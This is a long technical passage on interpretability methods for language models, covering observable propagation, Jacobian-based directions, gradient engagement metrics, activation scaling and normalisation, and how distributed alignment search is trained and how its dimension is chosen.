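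Observable propagation carries n backwards along a chosen path through a transformer. If an attention head's weights stay fixed, the head multiplies each token's activation by a matrix, so the method multiplies by the transpose of that matrix. For other nonlinear parts, it uses the gradient at a chosen point. Normalisation, which rescales the activation before each sublayer, had little influence on the directions in the paper's tests. The cosine similarity between directions computed with and without it never fell below 0.998.

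Dunefsky and Cohan tested the method on GPT-Neo-1.3B. The three attention heads with the largest effects in an intervention experiment were among the four with the longest vectors for "she" against "he". A second observable compared the logits of "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" with those of "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor". Along matching paths from a person's name, its vectors had cosine similarities of 0.966 and 0.977 with the pronoun vectors. This suggests that the model uses much the same information about names to predict pronouns and stereotyped occupations.

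They also compared observable propagation with directions trained on labelled examples. On pronouns, regression needed 60 prompts to match observable propagation's R² of about 0.945 for predicting the model's output. On the party of American politicians, observable propagation reached 0.43, regression 0.30 and the difference of means 0.06. The party comparison is somewhat uneven because regression was scored on held-out names and observable propagation on the whole dataset of 80.

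An observable describes an output rather than a context feature, so a researcher still has to check that the context moves the activation along the resulting direction. Fixing the attention weights also hides any effect of the context on which tokens the model attends to. Dunefsky and Cohan suggest this may be why one head had a long vector but little effect. Ordinary backpropagation through the whole network includes changes in attention, but only to first order around each input.

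### What the Jacobian can't identify

When the output is a whole later activation, the derivatives form a matrix called the Jacobian, J, with one row per output number. It is tempting to treat its singular vectors as the network's features. Suppose the later layers respond to features along unit vectors v₁, v₂ and so on, and each feature changes the output along its own unit vector w₁, w₂ and so on, with strength αᵢ. Then

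J = Σᵢ αᵢwᵢvᵢᵀ.

A singular value decomposition has the same form, but its vectors are always perpendicular. It recovers the features only if the vᵢ are exactly perpendicular to one another, the wᵢ are too, and the strengths all differ.

For example, let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with equal strengths and perpendicular output directions. The singular vectors in activation space are (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5, which point along v₁ + v₂ and v₁ − v₂, so neither is a feature. If J is the same on every input, more data would not help, because many different sets of features give the same J. The eigenvectors of G have the same problem because they are also always perpendicular.

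The plane that the two features span is still correct, so this matters little to a researcher who only needs the subspace. Second derivatives can help interpret the individual directions. If each feature passes through its own nonlinear function, the second derivatives form a three-way array that is a weighted sum of terms wᵢ ⊗ vᵢ ⊗ vᵢ. This decomposition can be unique even when the vectors are not perpendicular. The curvature that makes first-order scores less accurate is useful here, although computing it takes more work than computing first derivatives.

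Bushnaq and colleagues tested how interpretable Jacobian directions are. They whitened the activations, collected the Jacobians to the next layer over a dataset, and used the right singular vectors as a new basis. In small image classifiers, this isolated one direction per layer for distinguishing animals from vehicles, while principal components spread the distinction over several. Setting the coordinate along this direction to its average for the correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This confirms that the network uses the direction, though some improvement is unsurprising because the edit uses the true label.

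The method worked much less well on language models. In GPT-2 Small, the first four directions tracked position in the text, but a random sample of the others was hard to interpret, and principal components gave very similar results. This could be because the features aren't perpendicular, or because a layer has more features than dimensions (superposition), which Bushnaq and colleagues assumed does not happen.

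### How much of the loss gradient falls in a concept's subspace?

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, turned G into a measure of how sensitive a model's training loss is to a given subspace. Here g is the gradient of the next-token loss with respect to the activation. The share of its squared length inside the subspace is

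π = tr(UᵀGU)/tr(G).

A random subspace of k dimensions has an expected share of k/d, because the average of UUᵀ over all such subspaces is (k/d)I. Wang and colleagues define optimization engagement as log₂(π / (k/d)), where π is the share. Engagement is 0 when the share equals k/d and rises by 1 each time the share doubles. For parts of speech in Pythia-410M, k is 15 and d is 1,024, so the expected share is 1.5% and an engagement of 1 means a share of 2.9%.

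They measured this at 19 points during the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, for 12 concepts that included parts of speech, types of named entity and word frequency. Each subspace came from the weights of a linear classifier or regression. To check whether the result was specific to the concept, they also trained predictors on random labels, giving each word (or short sequence of tokens) a fixed label. They call the difference in engagement between the concept subspaces and the random-label subspaces "concept energy".

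In the comparison with random subspaces, engagement was positive for eight of the twelve concepts, including parts of speech and word frequency. For the other four, such as a word's depth in the sentence's grammatical structure, engagement was close to zero or negative for much of training. The random-label subspaces also had positive engagement for four of the eight, so part of the score for these four was not specific to the concept.

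Concept energy was more consistent. From training step 64 onwards, it was positive in 90% of the combinations of concept, layer and training step in the larger model and 87% in the smaller one, but the effects were often modest. In Pythia-410M, the median was 1.01 for word frequency (about twice the share of the random-label subspace), 0.38 for parts of speech (1.3 times) and 0.08 for grammatical depth (1.06 times).

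Wang and colleagues also report that concept energy usually peaks before the concept's decodability rises fastest, but this order depends heavily on how they define the timing of the energy. Energy came first for 11 of the 12 concepts in Pythia-410M and 9 in Pythia-1B when they used the first clear peak, but for only four concepts in each model when they used the point at which half of the total energy had accumulated.

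Classifier quality also affects engagement. Training the part-of-speech classifiers on less data raised peak engagement to between 1.7 and 3.1 times its original value, while peak concept energy stayed between 0.98 and 1.14 times its own. A high engagement score can therefore come from a poorly fitted subspace.

Wang and colleagues state that concept energy is not evidence that a model uses a concept. A subspace can contain other information that affects the loss, and concept energy doesn't test whether changing the concept moves the activation in a direction that affects the loss. The loss gradient also shrinks when the model is confident and correct, so the tokens it predicts badly have the most weight. A concept the model uses reliably on easy tokens could therefore have very low concept energy.

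## How should activations and context vectors be scaled?

In the two-neuron example, dividing the second neuron's activation by ten loses no information, but it raises the R² of the first principal component from 0.06 to 0.20. The R² of the discriminant direction stays at 0.56. Many of the methods described so far depend, like PCA, on the units of the activations, so seemingly routine preprocessing choices can determine which subspace a researcher finds.

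### Subtracting a mean

The formulas based on covariances assume that the average activation is zero, so each neuron's mean should be subtracted first. Skipping this step can badly distort the results when the mean is large. Suppose a constant 10 were added to the second neuron's activation. The direction with the largest mean square would then point almost entirely along that neuron, and its R² for the context would be below 0.001. The R² of a regression without an intercept would fall from 0.56 to 0.21, because subtracting the second neuron to cancel the nuisance would also shift every prediction by a constant.

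Subtracting the average within each group removes more variation than subtracting the overall average. The table shows three kinds of centring on the two short texts used earlier. Text A has the activations (4, 5) and (4, 3), and text B has (2, −1) and (6, 1).

| Average subtracted | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | (0, 3), (0, 1) | (−2, −3), (2, −1) |
| Per position | (1, 3), (−1, 1) | (−1, −3), (1, −1) |
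| Per document | (0, 1), (0, −1) | (−2, −1), (2, 1) |

After subtracting overall or per-position averages, text A still averages (0, 2) and text B (0, −2). After subtracting per-document averages, both texts average (0, 0), so a feature that is constant within each document, such as its language, no longer shifts the averages. Per-document centring is useful for studying features that vary within a document, such as the position of an item in a list, because it removes every constant difference between documents. Per-position centring removes the position component, but it also removes part of any feature that tends to occur at particular positions. With either method, the researcher should also centre C, using its own averages over the same groups. Otherwise, R² counts variation in the context that the centred activations can't predict.

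### Unit length and normalisation layers

Dividing each activation by its length prevents a few long activations from dominating the fit. For example, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Linear Concepts* before clustering activations into concepts. However, the division removes any information in the length. The centred activations (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8), so a strong and a weak version of the same feature become indistinguishable. Because the divisor differs between inputs, this step is also not a linear map and can change the result of every method, including the discriminant.

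Transformers perform a similar operation themselves. Before each sublayer reads the residual stream, a normalisation layer rescales the activation. The most common kind in recent language models, RMSNorm, computes

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ √d · h/‖h‖,

where g contains one learned gain per coordinate and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Apart from the gains, RMSNorm moves an activation along its own line through the origin, so an activation in a subspace stays in that subspace. Its coordinates do change, however. The French activation (6, 3, 3) has a coordinate of 3 along u₂, which becomes √3 × 3/√54 = 0.71. If an unrelated feature added a perpendicular vector that doubled the activation's length, the coordinate would become 0.35, although nothing along u₂ had changed. The gains then stretch the axes by different factors, which can tilt the subspace but preserves its dimension as long as no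 gain is zero.

The older LayerNorm first subtracts the mean of an activation's d numbers from each number. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, show that this deletes the component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). A subspace that contains this vector therefore loses a dimension. In practice, the deleted component is usually small. When they ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models, the activations had almost no component along this vector on average, even in the two models that use RMSNorm. The activations' lengths grew from layer to layer and varied widely, and normalisation reduced the spread in length by a factor of 10 to 100.

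A researcher studying the information available to the next sublayer should therefore fit the subspace to the normalised activations. For edits to the residual stream, the subspace should be fitted to the raw activations, because each layer adds its output to those.

RMSNorm also explains why the axes of the residual stream are partly arbitrary. Rotating an activation doesn't change its length, so we can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the network's outputs. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next layer's weights can absorb RMSNorm's gains. *KroQuant* (2026) compares normalising an activation directly with rotating it, normalising it and rotating it back. The largest difference is 0.0000017 for RMSNorm and 0.92 for LayerNorm, which treats (1, 1, …, 1) differently from other directions. But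 *SliceGPT* (2024) shows that moving LayerNorm's mean subtraction into the preceding weights turns a LayerNorm network into an equivalent RMSNorm network, so we can rotate LayerNorm networks too after this conversion.

### A few very large coordinates

Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives it a variance of 1. Without this step, a few coordinates can dominate a fit. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, activations reach about 8,000, according to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), while in Llama-3-8B they reach only 30 to 40. In models with such large values in the middle layers, one or two principal components explain 50–90% of the variance in those layers, while models without them need hundreds.

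Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, a study of negation in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. For each language, they averaged the difference between the activations of 150 negated sentences and their affirmative counterparts. In Gemma-3-4B, one coordinate out of thousands was about 2,000 times as large as the median coordinate and made up 86–93% of the resulting directions' squared length. The directions for different languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, which fell to 0.64 with that coordinate set to zero. In the smaller Gemma-3-1B, the coordinate was large in only some languages, and removing it raised the similarity from 0.54 to 0.64.

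The large coordinate had almost nothing to do with negation. Adding or subtracting the directions during translation made Gemma-3-4B insert or drop a "not", and removing the coordinate from the directions changed the success rate by only 0.4 percentage points on average. However, Nguyen and colleagues rescaled each edited direction to its original length before the test, which made the remaining coordinates roughly three times as large. Because of this rescaling, the test shows that the directions work without the large coordinate but can't rule out that it makes a small contribution.

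How to handle large activation values depends on where they occur. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes massive activations, which appear at very few tokens, from outlier features, which are large at most tokens. In two Llama 2 models, the two types occurred in different coordinates. Leaving out the affected tokens removes massive activations, which is one reason to exclude the first token of a text. If a coordinate is large but nearly constant, subtracting its mean removes most of the excess. Coordinates that are large and also vary need rescaling. Deleting them is riskier because they can have a function. For example, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces outliers in the last layer to a mechanism that favours frequent words.

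Rescaling coordinates also has a drawback, because the result depends on the axes. In the two-neuron example, both neurons have a variance of 5, so standardising them has no effect on the covariance direction, whose R² is 0.20. If we rotate the activations by 45°, the coordinates become (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2, which are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. Standardising these coordinates raises the R² of the covariance direction to 0.56. A network with RMSNorm could use either set of axes and compute the same function.

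### Which methods depend on the units?

The general case is an invertible linear map, which replaces every activation h by Ah. As in a transfer between models, the carrying directions K become AK and the reading directions W = Σ⁻¹K become A⁻ᵀW. The coordinates that the reading directions produce are

(A⁻ᵀW)ᵀAh = WᵀA⁻¹Ah = Wᵀh,

which is what they were before. In the example with the shrunken neuron, the weights (5, −4) become (5, −40), and the product is the same.

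Projecting onto the carrying directions, by contrast, can give new coordinates. If the first neuron's activation is added to the second, the covariance direction changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1). In terms of the original activations, the coordinate along it becomes 2h₁ + h₂ = 2c + 3z + e, and its R² falls from 0.20 to 4/41 ≈ 0.10.

| Method | Effect of an invertible linear map |
|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis, reduced-rank regression and canonical correlation, without a penalty | Same predictions |
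| LEACE | Same erasure, expressed in the new coordinates |
| Span of K, all directions kept | Subspace moves with the activations, but projections onto it can change |
| Principal components | Can change |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | Can change |
| Distributed alignment search | Different set of possible swaps, because perpendicular directions need not stay perpendicular |
| Any of these with a fixed penalty λ | Can change |

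Rotation affects none of them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, classify common measurements in a similar way. Canonical correlations stay the same under any invertible map, while cosines and principal subspaces stay the same only under rotations and uniform scaling. They argue that a claim about a model should not depend on arbitrary features of its parameters. This requirement is mild in the residual stream but strict inside an attention head, where multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves ordinary attention unchanged. Cosines and principal components of queries or keys can therefore differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function.

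### Whitening and its regularisation

Whitening replaces h with Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ), which rescales the activations and removes their correlations. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so the principal components of whitened activations are arbitrary. The carrying directions become Σ^(−1/2)K, and projecting onto them gives KᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), the best linear reading of the feature. The carrying and reading directions are therefore the same after whitening, and every method based on K becomes one based on Σ⁻¹K.

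Keeping only the top principal components before applying canonical correlation can make the result depend on the neurons' scales. SVCCA, a method for comparing networks, uses this order. Yao and colleagues point out that canonical correlation can't remove the dependence afterwards. If we kept one component in the two-neuron example, the final R² would be 0.06 or 0.20, depending on the scale of the second neuron.

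Whitening stretches directions with little variance, and these are the hardest to estimate. With too few inputs, some of them have an estimated variance of zero, and whitening would stretch them infinitely. Adding a constant λ to the diagonal of Σ prevents this, as it did for the discriminant. A common variant shrinks Σ towards a multiple of the identity:

Σ_γ = (1 − γ)Σ + γs̄I,

where s̄ is the average variance per direction and γ lies between 0 and 1. Punglia and colleagues use γ = 0.1 in their version of LEACE. A direction with no measured variance then gets a variance of 0.1s̄, so whitening stretches it by at most 1/√0.1 = 3.2 times as much as a direction with average variance.

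Regularisation provides this stability but makes the result depend on the units again. With a penalty of λ = 4.5, the regularised discriminant in the two-neuron example has an R² of 0.40. If the second neuron's activation is ten times smaller and λ stays the same, the R² drops to 0.20, because the penalty discourages the large weight required to compensate. A researcher who regularises should therefore rescale very small or very large coordinates first, and choose γ or λ by the error on held-out inputs.

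With few inputs, there is no benefit in avoiding the penalty to keep the results independent of units. When d ≥ n, an invertible linear map can turn almost any n × d matrix of activations into any other, so a method whose results don't change under such maps can't distinguish the network's activations from random numbers.

### Scaling the context vectors

Any invertible rescaling of C leaves the spans of K and Σ⁻¹K unchanged, so the scale of C affects the subspace only when k is smaller than the number of independent context dimensions. In that case, the scale determines which dimensions the subspace keeps. In the earlier example, the two context numbers are 0.2h₁, with a variance of 4, and h₂, with a variance of 1, so reduced-rank regression with k = 1 keeps h₁. If a change of units triples the second number, its variance becomes 9 and the method keeps h₂ instead.

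A researcher can scale the context vectors explicitly by minimising ‖(C − HUB)S‖², where the m × m matrix S weights the context dimensions. With S = I, dimensions count in proportion to their variance. Dividing each column of C by its standard deviation gives the columns equal weight, but if two columns are nearly identical, their shared content counts twice. Whitening C avoids this double counting and turns reduced-rank regression into canonical correlation analysis.

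When C encodes categories, its scaling determines how much rare categories influence the subspace. An indicator for a topic that occurs in 1% of texts has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, about 1/25 of the variance for a topic that occurs in half the texts. Whitening removes this difference, but with 1,000 texts the rare topic's direction is estimated from only about ten examples, so one dimension of the subspace may capture noise. Because the indicators add up to 1, their covariance matrix has no inverse, and the researcher has to drop one column before whitening. These problems don't arise for the calendar circle if all days are equally common, because the sine and cosine are then uncorrelated and have the same variance.

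### An inner product from the output vocabulary

Whitening is one way to define which directions count as perpendicular. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) proposes another, based on the model's vocabulary. A language model gives word y a probability proportional to exp(hᵀγ_y), where h is the final activation and γ_y is a learned vector for that word. For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ_y by Aγ_y and h by A⁻ᵀh leaves all probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on these probabilities, so it gives no reason to prefer the ordinary inner product, which determines angles and orthogonal projections.

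Their additional principle is that concepts which can vary freely should be perpendicular. English or French and male or female are such a pair, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. They assume that such concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. This narrows the choice to a family of inner products, from which they pick the simplest:

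⟨γ, γ′⟩ = γᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ′,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. They acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing this member of the family.

The corresponding squared length for a change δ in the final activation is δᵀCov(γ)δ, the variance across the vocabulary of the changes in logits that δ causes. A change is therefore long if it shifts the logits of different words by very different amounts, regardless of how much the activations vary in that direction. Computing this length doesn't require context vectors.

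Park and colleagues tested the proposal on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, and the exceptions were often related in meaning. They also used the inner product to convert differences between word vectors into steering directions. Moving the activation in the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" but did not change the relative likelihood of "King" and "king".

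The perpendicularity is weaker evidence than it looks. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats this kind of analysis with other concepts and finds that joy and sadness also appear perpendicular, although one would expect them to point in opposite directions. The same is true of nonsense categories, such as one that contains "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and of word vectors from an untrained model. Whitening pushes vectors towards perpendicularity, and random vectors in d dimensions have cosines of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. These results don't undermine the steering experiment, because it measured outputs.

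Park and colleagues did not address intermediate layers. A more recent approach covers them by measuring how much a small change in an activation alters the predicted probabilities. At the final activation, this gives the same formula as above, except that the covariance weights each word by its predicted probability. The Jacobian of the later layers converts this into a measure for an earlier layer. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, recommends this measure because ordinary distances between activations depend on arbitrary choices of coordinates. *FishBack* (2026) uses it for steering and tests three verb forms. For the same change in the target concept, side effects on other predictions were typically 1.8 to 3.6 times smaller than with standard methods in the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models.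 But the measure differs from input to input, so it doesn't by itself provide one subspace for a whole dataset.

### Normalising the score

Scaling choices also affect scores. R² doesn't depend on the units of H if the researcher refits an unpenalised predictor, but with several context numbers, the overall R² depends on how the researcher combines their individual R² values. In the example where the subspace keeps h₁, it predicts one context number perfectly and the other not at all. The average of the two R² values is 50%, but the subspace explains 80% of the context numbers' total variance.

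The share of squared length that a subspace captures, ‖Uᵀh‖²/‖h‖², equals the squared cosine between h and its projection. This holds only for orthogonal projections. When an oblique projection turns (0, 5) into (4, 5), the result is 1.28 times as long, but the cosine between the two vectors is 0.78. *Why bother with geometry?* (Mickus and Vázquez, 2023) therefore reports length ratios and cosines separately when splitting the activations of translation models into parts. It found that these scores could vary more between training runs on the same task than between models trained on different tasks, so a geometric score from one model may not apply to a retrained copy.

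The share of squared length that lies in a subspace also depends on how inputs are combined. Averaging the shares of individual vectors gives every vector equal weight, while pooling the squared lengths before dividing gives longer vectors more weight. For example, suppose the subspace is the first axis and the vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 3). Their shares are 100% and 10%, which average to 55%. Pooling gives (1 + 1)/(1 + 10), or about 18%.

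The figure of 47.9% that Punglia and colleagues report for ten dimensions in Qwen2.5-7B, mentioned earlier, is the average share over differences between translations, not the share of the total squared length. Every problem and each of the 55 language pairs has equal weight, so a translation that barely changes the activation counts as much as one that changes it greatly. Their method of scaling residuals to length one before fitting also gives vectors equal weight, so it suits this score better than the method based on language averages.

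The table gives the average share captured by ten dimensions in four models, at the middle layer where the language averages capture least. The subspaces came from competition problems (MATH), and the evaluation used other competition problems or 250 grade-school problems (MGSM).

| Model | Language averages, MATH | Unit-length residuals, MATH | Language averages, MGSM | Unit-length residuals, MGSM |
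|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 47.9% | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2% | 60.8% | 44.8% | 46.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.9% | 49.4% | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 41.5% | 47.9% | 32.8% | 39.5% |

Principal components fitted without any language labels are a stronger baseline than ten random dimensions, which would capture about 0.3%. On the grade-school problems, these components captured 26.5% in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM, more than the language averages did. A high share may therefore mean only that translation changes the activation along directions that vary a lot anyway.

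Deleting the ten dimensions derived from the language averages cut the accuracy of classifiers trained on unedited activations from 100% to 24–36% in three of the models, but only to 95% in R1-Distill. Deleting the label-free principal components had a similar effect in those three models, so the drop isn't specific to the language dimensions either.

Punglia and colleagues weakened the language subspace in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B while the model solved problems in eleven languages. The most accurate of 37 configurations raised the share of correct answers from 62.8% to 65.8% but lowered the share of answers in the language of the problem from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the right language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. The best configuration by this stricter measure removed a single dimension and reached 64.2%, but this gain still needs confirmation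 because the configuration was selected and evaluated on the same problems. Changing the prompt instead of the activations produced the same trade-off. Worked examples in Chinese raised accuracy in nine other languages by 3.4 percentage points but lowered the share of answers in the right language by 95 points.

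## Why is the matrix hard to train, and how many dimensions should it keep?

Methods based on means, covariances or gradients give U in one calculation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) has no closed-form solution, so it improves U in many small steps, each of which must preserve UᵀU = I. Without this condition, UUᵀ is not a projection, and a swap does not copy the source's coordinates correctly. For example, if k = 1 and the vector u has length 2, uuᵀ multiplies the component along u by 4.

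An ordinary gradient step breaks the orthonormality condition because the d × k matrices with orthonormal columns form a curved surface, the Stiefel manifold. For instance, u and −u both have length one, but their average is zero. The Grassmann manifold is the set of k-dimensional subspaces, where all orthonormal bases of the same subspace count as one point.

### One training step

Let Z be the d × k matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of U, and let η be the step size. One update has three parts:

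1. Remove the part of the gradient that lies inside the current subspace, leaving Z − UUᵀZ.
2. Compute the step Δ = −η(Z − UUᵀZ).
3. Replace U by an orthonormal matrix close to U + Δ.

The third part is a retraction, which makes the columns orthonormal again after the step. Since UᵀΔ = 0, we have (U + Δ)ᵀ(U + Δ) = I + ΔᵀΔ, so the columns of U + Δ are slightly too long and may no longer be perpendicular.

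Suppose u = (1, 0), the derivatives are (2, −3) and η = 0.25. Removing the part along u leaves (0, −3), so the step is (0, 0.75) and u moves to (1, 0.75), which has length 1.25. The table shows where four common retractions put the vector. *Efficient Optimization with Orthogonality Constraint* (2025) lists all four and treats the computation they require as the main obstacle to scaling such methods.

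| Retraction | New matrix | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| QR | Orthonormal factor from the QR decomposition of U + Δ | (0.800, 0.600) |
| Polar | (U + Δ)(I + ΔᵀΔ)^(−1/2) | (0.800, 0.600) |
| Cayley | (I − A/2)⁻¹(I + A/2)U | (0.753, 0.658) |
| Exponential | exp(A)U | (0.732, 0.682) |

Here A = ΔUᵀ − UΔᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A). QR makes the columns perpendicular one after another, while the polar method finds the orthonormal matrix nearest to U + Δ. Both preserve the span of U + Δ, so they give the same subspace and therefore the same loss. The other two rotate u slightly further, but the difference disappears as the steps get smaller.

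For d = 4,096 and k = 16, a QR decomposition takes on the order of dk², or one million, multiplications. The Cayley formula contains the inverse of a d × d matrix, but it can be computed by solving a 2k × 2k system because A has a rank of at most 2k. Inverting the full matrix would take on the order of d³, or 69 billion, multiplications. *Stiefel-AdamW* (2026) avoids solving the smaller system by repeating Y ← U + ½A(U + Y) a few times. It also proves that a small error in the retraction adds only a proportionate amount to the bound on the optimiser's total loss, so the iteration doesn't need to reach full precision.

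The polar method can also work without inverses. The Newton–Schulz iteration repeats

X ← 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX,

which uses only matrix multiplication and therefore runs fast on GPUs. Starting from the vector of length 1.25 in the example, the length becomes 0.898, then 0.985, then 0.9997. The iteration converges if every singular value of X lies between 0 and √3. Grishina, Smirnov and Rakhuba (2025), in *Accelerating Newton-Schulz Iteration for Orthogonalization via Chebyshev-type Polynomials*, replaced the fixed coefficients 1.5 and 0.5 with ones tuned to the range of the singular values, which made it converge noticeably faster on a random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix.

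### Training without a constraint

Another approach is to write the matrix as a function of numbers that can take any value, so that ordinary gradient descent works. Every rotation is the matrix exponential Q = exp(S) of some skew-symmetric matrix S. In two dimensions, S has one free number θ, and exp(S) is a rotation by the angle θ. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) uses this form to find the rotation that best matches the individual axes of one set of activations to those of another. The search starts at S = 0, where Q = I, so the starting axes are the network's own neurons.

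Householder reflections require less computation when k is small. A unit vector v defines the reflection I − 2vvᵀ, which reverses the direction v and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. The reflection with v = (0.316, −0.949) sends (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6), the same result as the QR step. A product of k reflections is always orthogonal, and its first k columns can span any k-dimensional subspace, so the researcher only has to train k vectors and divide each by its length. Todd and colleagues, whose search for a subspace is described below, used this form.

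The main obstacle to computing the exponential of a full d × d matrix is the memory it requires. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) trained a 4,096 × 4,096 rotation for Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model. They note that computing the exponential requires several copies of the matrix, which has 16.8 million entries. Joining the activations of ten tokens would have required a matrix with almost 1.7 billion entries, too many for the GPUs they used.

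For *RAVEL*, a benchmark for separating facts about the same entity, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained only the k columns of the matrix they needed. With k = 128 in Llama 2 7B, training took about 50 seconds per 1,000 examples. A method that selects whole neurons, and so needs no orthogonal matrix, took 35 seconds, so at this size the orthogonality constraint accounts for only a modest part of the running time.

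### How many parameters affect the loss?

A full rotation in d = 4,096 dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 = 8,386,560 free parameters, while a subspace of k = 16 dimensions has k(d − k) = 65,280. The matrix U has 65,536 entries, but its columns must satisfy 136 conditions (16 lengths and 120 right angles). Another 120 parameters are subtracted because rotating the 16 columns within their own span doesn't change the subspace.

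These last 120 parameters have no effect on the loss. DAS uses U only through P = UUᵀ, and replacing U with UR, for any k × k orthogonal matrix R, leaves P unchanged, as with the weekday plane. Every swap then gives the same activation, so L(UR) = L(U). A full rotation also has parameters that rotate the 4,080 unswapped coordinates among themselves, so in total over 99% of its parameters have no effect on the loss.

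A single column of a trained U therefore has no meaning of its own. Two training runs can find the same subspace but return different columns, so a researcher should compare the projections UUᵀ instead. Labelling individual columns requires another criterion for choosing the axes, such as picking the directions along which the projected activations vary most.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) trained 22-dimensional subspaces that carry the answer to two-digit sums and differences in Gemma4-12B, then used the model's output layer to split each one into two parts. Nine dimensions correspond to the directions that the output layer uses to tell the ten digits apart, and the output layer doesn't read the other 13. Swapping these 13 dimensions between numbers with the same first digit kept that digit the same and changed the next digit to the predicted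 one in 77.6% of cases. The split doesn't depend on which basis the training returns, so it has a meaning that the trained columns lack.

### Local optima and weak gradients

Even with an efficient update, gradient descent may not find the best subspace. For a single direction u, let δ = h_source − h_base, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation after the swap. The derivative of the loss with respect to u is

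(g·u)δ + (δ·u)g.

The first term is large if the later layers are sensitive to u, and the second is large if the base and source differ along u. Both are small at the start of training, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has a typical cosine of about 1/64 with any given vector. The swap itself changes the loss by (g·u)(δ·u), which is only about 1/4,096 of the product of the lengths of g and δ. Changing the step size doesn't help if these weak gradients point in different directions for different pairs and cancel out.

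Gradients also vanish if the chosen token has no effect on the output, whatever u is. Pairs whose output the hypothesis predicts will stay the same are a milder problem. In the two-neuron "and" network, 12 of the 16 pairs are already correct without a swap, so most of the training signal comes from the other four. Including more pairs whose output should change strengthens that signal, but the others are still needed to penalise directions that change too much.

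The curvature of the later layers creates local optima. If those layers were linear, the average change in loss would be tr(UᵀMU), where M is the average of (gδᵀ + δgᵀ)/2 over all pairs. The k eigenvectors of M with the lowest eigenvalues minimise this expression, which has no other local minima. We could start training from these eigenvectors to avoid the weak gradients of a random start. But they depend on the gradient at the base activation, so, like first-order attribution scores, they can be misleading when the output is saturated.

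The usual remedy is to train several times from different random starts. Wu and colleagues trained three times for each location and reported the best result, reasoning that the best attainable subspace corresponds to the global optimum. Reporting the best result is a reasonable way to show that a good subspace exists, but it overstates what a typical run achieves. Juan and colleagues instead averaged their transfer results over all nine pairings of three training runs. A researcher who wants to keep only the best run should select it using different data from the final test.

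The choice of layer can matter even more than the random start. Huang and colleagues found that subspaces trained on early layers to capture facts about a city did not generalise to cities outside the training data. Searching over layers and positions as well as random starts makes a false result more likely to look good by chance.

### Overfitting

A subspace can fit training pairs that have nothing in common. In the linear approximation, the change in output for one pair depends on two numbers, g·u and δ·u. If the g and δ vectors for these pairs are all linearly independent, a single direction u can set both numbers for up to d/2 pairs. For d = 4,096, one direction could change the outputs of 2,048 unrelated pairs as desired. The changes would be small because u has length one, but more dimensions allow larger changes. It is therefore essential to measure accuracy on new pairs, since a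 good fit to the training pairs doesn't show that they share a feature.

Wu and colleagues trained a subspace on the first layer of a 7-billion-parameter network with random weights, which could not do the task. For some tokens, the swaps gave the predicted output up to 69% of the time, slightly more than the 66% expected from always giving the most frequent answer. They also found a subspace that made the network answer "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". The accuracy fell to 0% when they changed the prompts or applied the subspace to a second random network. In the trained model, the subspaces remained almost as accurate after the same changes to the prompts.

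### Choosing k with a sweep

The simplest way to choose k is to train subspaces with several values of k and compare their accuracy on held-out pairs. For a feature with g categories, g − 1 is a reasonable first guess, because the category means span at most that many dimensions. The feature may take up fewer dimensions if the network places its categories on a curve, as with the days of the week, or more if its effect also depends on the input.

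In DAS, unlike in regression, adding dimensions can worsen the fit to the training data, because a swap copies everything in the subspace along with the feature. With k = d, it copies the whole activation, so the output should be the source's answer. If the hypothesis predicts an answer that differs from both the base's and the source's, accuracy usually rises with k, stays level while there are unused directions to add, and then falls. If the prompts differ only in the feature, such as whether they instruct the model to use the context or its memory, copying everything is correct, so accuracy doesn't fall and can't show that k is too large.

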